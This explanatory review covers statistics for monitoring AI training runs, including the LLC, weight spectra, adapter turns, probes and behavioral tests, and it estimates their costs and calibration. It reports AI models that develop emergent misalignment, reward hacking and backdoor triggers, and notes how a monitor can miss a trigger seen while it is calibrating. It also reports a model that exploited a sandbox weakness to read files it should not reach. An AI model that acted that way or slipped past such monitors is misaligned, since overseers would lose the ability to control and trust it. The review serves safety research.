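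Elliott and colleagues also estimated the LLC using only levels with the cheese in the corner, where the network earns exactly the same reward in the second and third phases. The LLC still often spiked or changed slope when the network switched from seeking the corner to seeking the cheese. This result is more promising for monitoring, because a monitor for misgeneralization would need to detect a change of goal on inputs where the behavior looks the same.

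But these estimates varied widely within and between runs, and there are no hit or false-alarm rates for them. The networks were also still training on levels with the cheese elsewhere. Without those levels, the reward would not push a network to switch goals, so there might be no transition to detect. Every switch in this experiment was also from the wrong goal to the right one.

### Why training might settle on the wrong goal

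The free-energy formula, which weighs regret against complexity, gives Elliott and colleagues a reason to expect misaligned policies. A simpler policy with a higher regret is preferred when

difference in LLC > (*n*/ln *n*) × difference in regret,

where *n* is the number of episodes. The mean LLCs of the second and third phases differ by about 203. After 10,000 episodes, the corner policy would therefore win if it cost less than about 0.19 of reward per episode, on a scale where the maximum is 1. After a million episodes, it would win only if it cost less than 0.003.

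More training should therefore eliminate a wrong goal that lowers reward. But if the cheese is always in the corner, the two policies get the same reward, so the right-hand side is zero and the simpler policy remains favored however long training continues.

Elliott and colleagues extend the argument to reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. They also suggest that acquiring resources could be simpler to represent than a separate policy for each environment. An agent might then learn to acquire resources even where another policy would earn more reward.

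The argument depends on three assumptions. Gradient descent must rank solutions roughly as a Bayesian learner would, which remains unproved. The theorem behind the formula also assumes that no episode can earn more than the best policy would earn on average from the same start, which excludes most games of chance. The third assumption is that the intended policy is the more complex one. A backdoor, meaning harmful behavior that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger, adds a rule to an otherwise normal model. This would probably raise the LLC, so a monitor that flagged only simpler models would miss it.

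### Sudden turns in emergent misalignment

Finetuning a language model on a narrow task can cause harmful behavior well beyond that task. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues finetuned models to write insecure code that users had not asked for. As *Follow the Gradient* (2026) recounts, the models then gave malicious advice and acted deceptively on unrelated questions. Models trained on secure code, or on insecure code written for teaching purposes, did not. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and later work produced it by finetuning models on bad medical and financial advice.

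*Follow the Gradient* also describes an explanation similar to the argument from simplicity. On this account, being harmful in general is a more stable solution, with a lower loss, than being harmful in only one subject. A natural test would be to compare the LLCs of a broadly misaligned model and a narrowly misaligned one.

In 2025, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues looked for a sudden change in the weights. They trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, while leaving the original model unchanged. Their smallest adapter had rank 1, meaning its weight matrix is the product of one column of numbers and one row, so its direction is easy to follow during training. They reported that this direction turned sharply, along with a peak in the gradient norm, and linked both to the onset of misalignment.

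The calculation compares three checkpoints. If *v* is the adapter's column at the current step, it takes the cosine similarity of two differences:

(*v* five steps earlier − *v*) and (*v* five steps later − *v*).

A straight path gives −1, a right-angle turn gives 0, and a complete reversal gives +1. Because the formula uses a later checkpoint, an operator could not detect a turn until at least five steps after it happened.

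Julian Arnold and Niels Lörch compared the peak in the gradient norm with changes in the model's behavior. They measured behavior with order parameters, which in physics are quantities that change value across a transition, applied here to properties of the model's answers such as alignment. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (Truong, 2026), a speculative paper comparing learning with chemistry, reports that Arnold and Lörch found behavior changed well after the gradient norm peaked. If so, the peak would be an early signal, and it would be easy to monitor because many training programs already log the gradient norm. But seeing the peak in runs that become misaligned doesn't show how often it also appears in harmless finetuning.

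In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) finetuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. In each phase, they tracked the gradient norm, changes in the adapter's direction, and the share of misaligned answers to eight harmless questions.

The adapter turned sharply at about step 200 of the first phase, but the researchers found no matching change in misalignment. In the later phases it turned repeatedly, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. An alarm for sharp turns would therefore have gone off during training on safe advice. The gradient norm had one isolated spike at about step 200, which the researchers call spurious, and more spikes when they switched the data.

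The negative result from Rao and colleagues also has weaknesses. They measured the turn at step 200 in a rank-1 adapter but compared it with misalignment scores from a run with much larger, rank-32 adapters. They also tested behavior less often than they measured the weights, which makes it harder to tell which changed first. Their experiment is a good reason to doubt that the turn is a general signal, but it doesn't rule out a link between the turn and misalignment in the original runs.

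The behavior also depended on details of the data. At first, training on a few dozen safe examples seemed to correct the model's misalignment, and further training on risky advice didn't bring it back. Then Rao and colleagues noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After they matched the lengths, further training on risky advice made the model misaligned again. A weight statistic tested only on the original data could have detected the change in answer length rather than the change in alignment.

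*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found emergent misalignment consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both from families with more than 200 billion weights, although Nghiem and colleagues produced it in models with 7 to 9 billion. Models that became misaligned usually mastered the narrow task first. Stopping training early avoided the misalignment in most cases and kept more than 90 percent of the task performance. A developer could decide when to stop by testing behavior at intermediate checkpoints, without computing any statistic of the weights.

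Training loss is another possible alternative to weight statistics as a warning signal. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried different learning-rate schedules for one narrow finetuning task and found no strong examples of a run with better alignment at a similar or lower loss. The loss may therefore roughly indicate how far the damage has progressed in a run known to be dangerous. It cannot identify dangerous runs by itself, because it also falls during harmless finetuning.

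### Directions in the weight difference

A turn in an adapter shows that something changed, but not what. To identify the change, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, subtract a model's original weights from its finetuned weights and compute the singular vectors of the difference. The vectors with the largest singular values are the directions in which finetuning changed a layer's outputs most.

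Their monitor takes the top 20 directions from each of two matrices in every layer. As the model processes ordinary conversations, the monitor records the lowest and highest cosine similarity between the model's activations and each direction. It flags any input that produces a similarity outside the range seen so far for that direction, then widens the range to include the new value.

If *n* ordinary inputs arrive in random order, the latest has a 1/*n* chance of being the highest so far along any one direction, and the same chance of being the lowest. With *t* directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about 2*t*/*n*. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so the bound drops to 1 percent after 256,000 inputs.

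The monitor was tested on models with backdoors and on models that had undergone unlearning, which is finetuning meant to remove knowledge. For the unlearned models, it was supposed to flag questions about the removed topic.

| Type of model | Relevant cases flagged | False alarms on ordinary conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor in an adapter, four trigger types | 100% | 0.2–0.4% |
| Backdoor in an adapter, multiple triggers | 67% | 0.2% |
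| Backdoor from full finetuning | 93–100% | 0.6% |
| Backdoor from poisoned human feedback | 99.8% | 0.7% |
| Harry Potter facts removed | 91% | 1.8% |
| Hazardous biology and cyber knowledge removed | 36% | 0.7% |
| Harmful content suppressed | 95% | 0.9% |

Zhong and Raghunathan summarize the backdoor results as 93 to 100 percent, which leaves out the model that scored 67 percent. They attribute its low score to its trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", which were also common in the ordinary conversations. Other trigger words gave a much better result. The explanation is plausible, but it also means the monitor can miss a harmful behavior that occurs while the monitor is learning what is normal, because its normal range widens to include that behavior.

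Weight directions matter more than the amount of change. On five models with backdoors from poisoned feedback, a monitor based on the size of the change in activations caught between 11.5 and 97 percent of triggered prompts. A monitor based on the weight directions caught at least 98.7 percent on all five.

A direction can also help identify the behavior that changed, unlike a single number such as sharpness. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through three public models and had a language model describe the conversations with the most extreme values in each direction. Emoji were mentioned in 26 descriptions for Qwen 2.5, one for OLMo and two for Llama. When they tested how often the models used emoji, Qwen did so in 50 percent of its responses, OLMo in 26 percent and Llama in 6 percent.

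The audit can only find behavior that occurs somewhere in the conversations, so a backdoor stays hidden until someone uses the trigger. The descriptions can also omit a topic that was in the training data. About 2 to 4 percent of OLMo's sampled finetuning examples were political, but no direction had a political description. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that those examples may not have changed the model's behavior.

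This is the strongest evidence that the spectrum of a weight change can reveal harmful behavior, but it comes from finished models. An operator could subtract one checkpoint from the next and apply the same method during training. Zhong and Raghunathan did not test this, so its lead time is unknown. The method would still need inputs that bring out the new behavior.

### Vocabulary collapse in preference training

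The standard measurements can also improve while a model breaks down. In preference training, a model learns to assign higher probability to responses that people or a scoring system prefer. In *ECHO*, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-2-7B on lists of four responses to driving situations, ranked by how severe their consequences would be. The model ranked the best response first in 99.5 percent of new lists. But when it generated its own responses, 96 percent degenerated, mostly into repetitions of the meaningless token "textt".

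The training loss depended only on the differences between the responses' scores. If a good response scores −2 and a bad one −5, and both drop by 20, the difference is still 3, so the loss stays the same. Li and colleagues found that training had added nearly the same shift to the model's final activations at every position, for both good and bad responses. In four collapsing runs, this shift lowered both scores by 15 to 65 nats per token but changed the difference between them by less than 3. It also raised the score of one token until that token dominated the output.

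Several interventions support this explanation. Adding the shift to an untrained copy of the base model made the same token take over, while random shifts of the same size did not. Subtracting half of the shift's effect from the collapsed model's output scores reduced the share of degenerate responses from 100 percent to zero on 60 prompts.

Li and colleagues measure how close a model is to collapse with a ratio they call the dose. It is the boost that the shift gives a token, divided by the base model's lead for its own top token. If the top token leads by 10 and the shift adds 12, the dose is 1.2. In all nine model lineages they tracked every 50 steps, the median dose exceeded 1 before the token took over the output. However, it reached 2.75 in Llama-3.2-3B, which never collapsed and wrote almost as fluently as before. A dose above 1 seems necessary for this kind of collapse but not sufficient.

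Li and colleagues also report an earlier sign in seven of the nine lineages, where the token that eventually took over was among the eight most boosted tokens up to 1,200 steps beforehand. But every model, including a healthy one, has eight most boosted tokens, so an operator would need a further rule to turn the list into an alarm. They acknowledge that they identified this signal only in completed runs.

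The best forecast came from the learning rate. In two runs that trained all the weights of Llama-2-7B, the collapse came when the sum of the learning rates over all steps so far reached about 0.00017. Before a third run, this total was used to predict a collapse between steps 200 and 300, and the run collapsed at step 250. The forecast required no measurement of the network, but it was tested only once, on the same base model. The threshold could not apply to every training method, because direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard method, caused no collapse even in runs three times as long.

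The dose is an activation statistic. Monitoring the final weight matrix, the unembedding matrix, whose effective rank fell when Pythia-14M deteriorated, would probably have missed this problem. When Li and colleagues kept only the trained rows of this matrix and removed the shift, the runaway token ranked first at no more than 1.5 percent of positions, compared with at least 98 percent for the shift alone. The damage came from changes in earlier layers, which the spectrum of the final matrix would not reflect.

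Reading the model's output would have revealed the collapse, but an automatic count of repetitions did not always detect it. For Gemma-2-9B, the count flagged no degenerate responses, although 11 of 12 saved samples cycled through forms of the word "crash".

### Reward hacking

No 2026 study of reward hacking appears to have used sharpness, the LLC, tail exponents or the rank of weight matrices as a warning sign. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) comes closest, using gradient patterns to separate cheating responses from genuine ones. Its method classifies individual responses, not the state of the network. In its training runs, the share of cheating responses rose gradually until they dominated, so a statistic that detects abrupt changes might have missed the rise.

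Other monitors rely on outputs or internal representations. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes methods that track response length, or alter responses slightly to see whether the reward changes for irrelevant reasons. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) uses representations from inside the reward model, the network that scores the responses. It measures the share of responses whose representations are at least as extreme as the most unusual 1 percent or so of normal responses. A share near 1 percent is normal, and a much higher one suggests hacking.

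Testing a weight statistic would require two sets of runs on the same tasks, one with a scoring flaw that the model can exploit and one with the flaw fixed. The second set would be used to measure the false-alarm rate. Elliott and colleagues' argument suggests that exploiting the flaw may be simpler than doing the task. If so, runs in which the model exploits it should end with a lower local learning coefficient (LLC) than the repaired runs.

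## Cost, calibration and rival monitors in a real training run

Anyone who monitors a real training run has to choose a statistic before knowing what the model will learn. The choice depends on how much computation each check takes, whether a threshold from earlier runs still applies, and whether an ordinary test would work better.

### What each check costs

The example here is a language model with 7 billion weights in 32 layers, each with four matrices of 4,096 × 4,096 and three of 11,008 × 4,096. Running text through it (a forward pass) takes about two arithmetic operations per weight for every token. A small benchmark of 500 multiple-choice questions, at 200 tokens each, therefore takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ operations. A graphics processor that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would finish it in 3.5 seconds. For the same number of tokens, a gradient takes about three times as many operations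 as a forward pass, and a Hessian-vector product about six times as many.

Finding the singular values of an *N* × *M* matrix takes roughly 4*NM*² − 4*M*³/3 operations, or 8.6 × 10¹³ for all 224 matrices. The table compares this with the other checks. Every check except the singular values and the smaller LLC estimate uses batches of 100,000 tokens, the same amount of text as the benchmark.

| Check | Computation (benchmark = 1) | Processor time |
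|---|---|---|
| Singular values of every layer | 0.06 | 0.2 seconds |
| Small benchmark | 1 | 3.5 seconds |
| Critical sharpness, six forward passes | 6 | 21 seconds |
| Commutator defect, one pair of batches | 12 | 42 seconds |
| LLC, 2 chains of 210 steps, 1,024 tokens per step | 13 | 45 seconds |
| Sharpness, 100 Hessian-vector products | 600 | 35 minutes |
| LLC, 20 chains of 200 steps | 12,000 | 12 hours |

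These times are rough estimates from operation counts. Singular value routines use graphics processors inefficiently, but even at a hundredth of the assumed speed they would take only about 20 seconds.

Computation is a minor obstacle for most of these statistics. Training this model on 4 trillion tokens takes as much computation as running 120 million of the small benchmarks. A thousand sharpness measurements would add 0.5 percent to the training computation, a thousand of the larger LLC estimates would add 10 percent, and a thousand of any other check would add less than 0.1 percent.

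Hessian iteration has a software problem that critical sharpness avoids. Kalra and colleagues explain that fast attention programs such as Flash Attention typically lack the second derivatives Hessian iteration needs, and that most sharpness studies have stopped at around 10 million weights. A developer could switch to a slower attention program for the measurement, but would then have to maintain code that the main run doesn't use.

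Computing the commutator defect involves subtracting two nearly identical sets of weights. The 16-bit formats common in training keep only two or three significant digits, so rounding error could be larger than the difference. Storing the weights in 32-bit format avoids this but takes 28 gigabytes per copy for a 7-billion-parameter model.

Most of the difficulty in estimating the LLC is in choosing the sampler's settings. The smaller estimate in the table uses settings from *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026), which calibrated the sampler on single attention heads and then scaled the settings by hand for whole layers and the full model. The paper also averaged over every step, including early steps that other studies discard, which can make the estimate too low.

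Small models are much easier to measure. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, estimating the LLC took about an hour per training run on a TPU, Google's machine-learning chip. But the largest networks in Hitchcock and Hoogland's sampler test were one-seventieth the size of the example model. The exact calculation at less degenerate solutions was practical only for networks with up to about 10,000 weights.

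### Settings that move the baseline

Setting a threshold requires a baseline, but developers usually do only one full training run of a frontier model. They can compare that run with its own earlier stages or use a threshold from smaller models. Changes in the training settings can make either approach unreliable.

The AdamW optimizer adjusts each weight separately, while Muon, a newer optimizer, treats each update as a matrix and sets all its singular values to about one. If the original update had singular values of 10, 1 and 0.1, Muon would move the weights almost equally in all three directions. This difference matters for large models because developers have used Muon to train Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 (Pang, Fang and colleagues, *HTMuon*, 2026).

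Muon tends to produce flatter weight spectra than Adam. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) found that attention weights had a higher stable rank and spectral entropy under Muon than under Adam throughout training. *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* (Beneventano, Abdelmoneum and Poggio, 2026) compared Muon with AdamW on small models. On text, stable rank collapsed under AdamW but not under Muon, and Muon reached a lower validation loss. On images, stable rank did not collapse under either optimizer, and AdamW produced the better model. A fall in stable rank could therefore be routine for one combination of optimizer and data and unusual for another.

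The normal amount of change also differs between optimizers. *The Stability of Singular Distribution* (2026) measured how much the distribution of singular values changes during pretraining. After an early burst, the measure settled at around 0.001 with Adam and 0.0001 with Muon. An alarm set at 0.0005 would therefore go off almost constantly with Adam, but wouldn't go off with Muon even if the measure rose fourfold.

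Activation statistics have the same problem. In *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026), the average effective rank of GPT-2's activations was 11.1 with Adam and 16.0 with Muon. *Spectral Lens* (2026) found that changing the batch size also altered the activation spectrum, even when the architecture stayed the same, and that the effect was larger under Muon. Increasing the batch size partway through a run could therefore set off an alarm calibrated on the earlier part.

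Ordinary weight decay shrinks every singular value by the same percentage, so by itself it leaves effective rank, stable rank and the tail exponent α unchanged. It affects them only in combination with the loss, which rebuilds some directions while others fade, so the effect is hard to predict from the weight-decay setting alone. The direct effect on curvature is tiny. By the formula from Kalra and colleagues, a weight decay of 0.1 lowers the stability limit from 6,666.7 to 6,666.6 at a learning rate of 0.0003. By contrast, raising Adam's momentum from 0.9 to 0.95 roughly doubles the limit.

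Layers of different shapes also need different thresholds, as Hu and colleagues showed for α. In the 7-billion-weight example, a random square matrix has a stable rank of about 1,024, while a random 11,008 × 4,096 matrix, with the same number of columns, has a stable rank of about 1,580. An alarm for values below 1,200 would flag every square matrix before training began.

Dividing each statistic by its own earlier value removes such constant differences, but not the effects of changes the developer makes during the run, such as a new batch size or a falling learning rate. Pilot runs with the same optimizer and the same planned changes would show how the statistic responds to those changes, but a pilot that matches the full run in every respect would need as much compute as the full run.

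Small pilot runs can sometimes make the alarm unnecessary. Howe examined five Pythia models with 70 million to 410 million weights, all trained with the same batch size and context length. All five began to copy repeated sequences at about 2.1 billion tokens, so a developer could have used the smallest model to forecast when the largest would learn to copy. The shared timing also limits how well these models can be used to test alarms. Because each configuration was run only once, they can't be used to test whether an alarm predicts differences between seeds.

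### Training toward a good-looking statistic

If low rank or a tail exponent near 2 is a sign of a good model, a developer might try to produce it directly. This can improve the model, but it also changes what the statistic means.

In *Spectral Weight Decay*, Andriianov, Veprikov and Beznosikov (2026) replaced ordinary weight decay with a version that subtracts about the same amount from every singular value. Subtracting 0.05 reduces a singular value of 10 by 0.5 percent and one of 0.1 by 50 percent, so the smallest singular values approach zero first. In a language model with 257 million weights, this method cut the average effective rank by a factor of 2.17 and raised the validation loss by only 1.1 percent.

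With this method, a model with 500 million weights could be compressed by a factor of 1.89 with a 4 percent increase in loss, compared with 1.14 after ordinary weight decay. When 60 percent of the training labels for handwritten digits were random, the method raised accuracy on correctly labeled test images by up to 17.8 percentage points. But the penalty itself would trigger an alarm for low effective rank, whether or not the model had learned anything new.

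Pang and colleagues instead trained toward heavier tails with an optimizer called HTMuon. It raises each singular value of the update to the power 0.125, whereas Muon sets them all to one. With HTMuon, a direction whose singular value is a ten-thousandth of the largest gets a step about a third as large as the strongest direction's. If the original update's singular values fall off as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, its spectrum has an α of 1.5. After HTMuon's change, α is 5, and after Muon's there is no tail.

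Models trained with HTMuon had a lower average α than those trained with Muon, and lower perplexity.

| Model size | AdamW | Muon | HTMuon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million weights | 31.85 | 28.80 | 27.88 |
| 135 million | 23.33 | 22.23 | 21.25 |
| 350 million | 16.96 | 16.81 | 16.79 |
| 1 billion | 15.11 | 14.33 | 14.17 |

HTMuon's gain over Muon was much smaller in the two larger models, though in the largest it ran only on every fifth step. Muon beat AdamW at every size, although other studies found that Muon produces flatter spectra. A better model can therefore have a flatter spectrum, and a heavier tail produced by the optimizer is weak evidence that the model has learned more.

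Other methods use α more directly. Hu and colleagues describe an existing method that gives layers with a high α a larger learning rate. *A Spectral Renormalization-Group View of Learning* proposes an optimizer extension that nudges layers toward an α of 2. The same paper points out that two layers with α values of 1.5 and 2.5 average 2. An optimizer that targeted the average could therefore reach 2 while one layer was in the range the theory associates with overfitting.

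Once training pushes a statistic toward a target, reaching the target mostly shows that the push worked. A developer could keep another statistic out of training and use it only for monitoring. That statistic should measure something quite different from the trained one, because a penalty on singular values can change effective rank, stable rank and α at the same time.

### Tests, probes and subset losses

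A behavioral test at each checkpoint is the most direct rival. It measures the ability or fault itself, so an alarm is easy to interpret. Running the small benchmark on a thousand checkpoints would take only about an hour of processor time.

Checkpoints can be too far apart to catch a fast change. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* reports an attempt to obtain intermediate versions of GPT-4o by finetuning it on successive pieces of a dataset. Small pieces produced no measurable change, and large ones skipped the transition. The researchers instead lowered the learning rate to 3 percent of its usual value, which avoided 76.5 percent of the misalignment and kept 97.7 percent of the task performance. A weight statistic could show where to test more closely, if the developer has saved enough checkpoints. Behavioral tests also miss faults that nobody thought to test for, and harmful behavior that appears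 only after an unknown trigger.

A linear probe is a simple classifier, trained on labeled examples, that tests for one chosen property by computing a weighted sum of the model's activations. Probes are already used outside training. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) describes Anthropic's work on combining them with other classifiers to block attempts to bypass a deployed model's safeguards.

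Probes often stop giving new information early in pretraining. In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) applied probes to 37 checkpoints of an OLMo-2 model with 1 billion weights. One probe distinguished sentences such as "She betrayed the woman" from "She greeted the woman". Its accuracy reached about 94 percent by step 4,000 and barely changed over the next 32,000 steps. A classifier that used only which words were present reached 86 percent, so much of the probe's accuracy may come from recognizing individual words.

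In a harder set of sentences, the moral judgment depended on context, such as whether a lie was meant to protect someone or humiliate them. The probe for these sentences passed 70 percent accuracy at about step 5,000, compared with step 1,000 for the simpler sentences. An operator relying on the simpler probe would have concluded too early that the model could represent moral distinctions in context.

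To get more information from the saturated probe, Reblitz-Richardson measured its fragility, meaning how much random noise in the activations is needed to push accuracy below 60 percent. The average noise level needed fell from 18.3 at step 4,000 to 4.7 at step 36,000. This drop mostly reflects smaller activations, which the same amount of noise damages more, rather than a more brittle representation. After correcting for activation size, the measure was nearly flat, going from 13.8 to 15.0.

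A probe can also detect a problem reliably without giving advance warning. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) tested probes for detecting when a language model gets stuck in a loop. On a Mistral model, they caught 99 percent of the failures, but mostly after the loop had begun. On Llama and Apertus models, more than half of the alarms came in time. These failures occurred during text generation, not training.

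The third rival monitor is the loss on chosen subsets of text, such as computer code or repeated passages. If a new skill lowers the loss by 1 nat on one token in 200, the average loss falls by only 0.005 nats, which is easy to miss, while the loss on a subset containing only those tokens falls by 1 nat. The developer still has to guess which subset will matter, and a change in the model's goal that leaves its predictions unchanged won't affect the loss on any subset.

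The ordinary loss can be a strong baseline. Howe compared it with the attention pattern that precedes copying in the five Pythia models, choosing the best loss threshold in hindsight. The attention pattern appeared before the loss signal in four of the five models, but the loss gave more warning than Howe had predicted. Using the attention pattern also required knowing which mechanism to look for.

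A weight statistic that needs no labels would be most useful where the rival monitors have nothing to measure, such as when a model gains an unexpected ability or its goals change without altering its behavior on the inputs being checked. Because a change in rank or curvature doesn't identify what to test, the statistic would have to trigger a broad search, such as an automated audit across many situations.

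### What developers and regulators use

Anthropic's published safety evidence comes largely from behavior and from what goes into training. In its *Alignment Risk Update* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), the section on monitoring during training covers the training environments, the training data, and efforts to find weaknesses in the monitoring of reinforcement learning. It also covers "Goodharting", in which training improves a measure without improving what the measure stands for.

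In a system card, Anthropic lists reports from pilot use, automated monitoring of internal use, a review of training data and an automated behavioral audit. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports findings from monitoring the model's responses and from outside testers, who saw the model exploit a sandbox weakness to read files it should not have reached.

These monitors can also fail. Anthropic reported finding errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes while developing Mythos Preview, though it did not think they posed significant safety risks. A monitor based on weights might fail in different ways, which is one reason to use it as a backup.

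Anthropic does not name weight spectra, sharpness or the LLC among these kinds of evidence, though its engineers may record such quantities internally. Developers' researchers have published work on curvature, but for purposes other than looking for dangerous abilities. Kalra and colleagues, who worked at Meta, used critical sharpness to study training stability and choose a data mix.

Developers who sign the European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI are expected to run lighter evaluations during the development of models that could pose systemic risks. Set amounts of time or training compute can trigger these evaluations. Developers are also expected to complete a full risk assessment before putting the model on the market, and to report to the EU's AI Office. The code doesn't prescribe spectral or curvature statistics, but a developer could use one as an additional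 trigger for the lighter evaluations.

### Deciding what an alarm should trigger

An action is worth taking if

share of genuine alarms × loss avoided > cost of the action.

If only 3 percent of alarms are genuine, as in the earlier calculation for Wang and colleagues' alarm when transitions are rare, the developer would have to respond to about 32 alarms for each genuine one. If each response is an automated audit that takes 10 processor-hours, finding each real transition would take about 320 processor-hours, less than 0.3 percent of the roughly 117,000 used by the full training run.

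Training takes about ten days on 500 processors, so halting the run for one day wastes 12,000 processor-hours, or about a tenth of the run's computation. Halting for a day at each of the 32 alarms would waste more than three times the computation of the entire run. If heeding a genuine warning would save the whole run, halting is worthwhile only when more than about 10 percent of alarms are genuine. The required share is lower if the harm goes beyond wasted computation.

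Developers don't need an alarm for a test that uses very little compute, because they can run it at every checkpoint. An alarm is more useful for the 10-hour audit, which would add almost 9 percent to the run if repeated at a thousand checkpoints. If the alarm fired at half of the checkpoints and caught 80 percent of transitions, auditing only when it fired would halve that overhead. Auditing a random half would catch 50 percent of transitions, so the alarm would improve detection by 30 percentage points.

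A developer can often respond to an alarm without stopping training, by auditing a saved checkpoint while the run continues. If the audit finds a problem, the developer loses only the steps taken since that checkpoint. This is riskier when the model uses tools or can reach outside systems during training, because going back to an earlier checkpoint does not undo anything the model has done with them.
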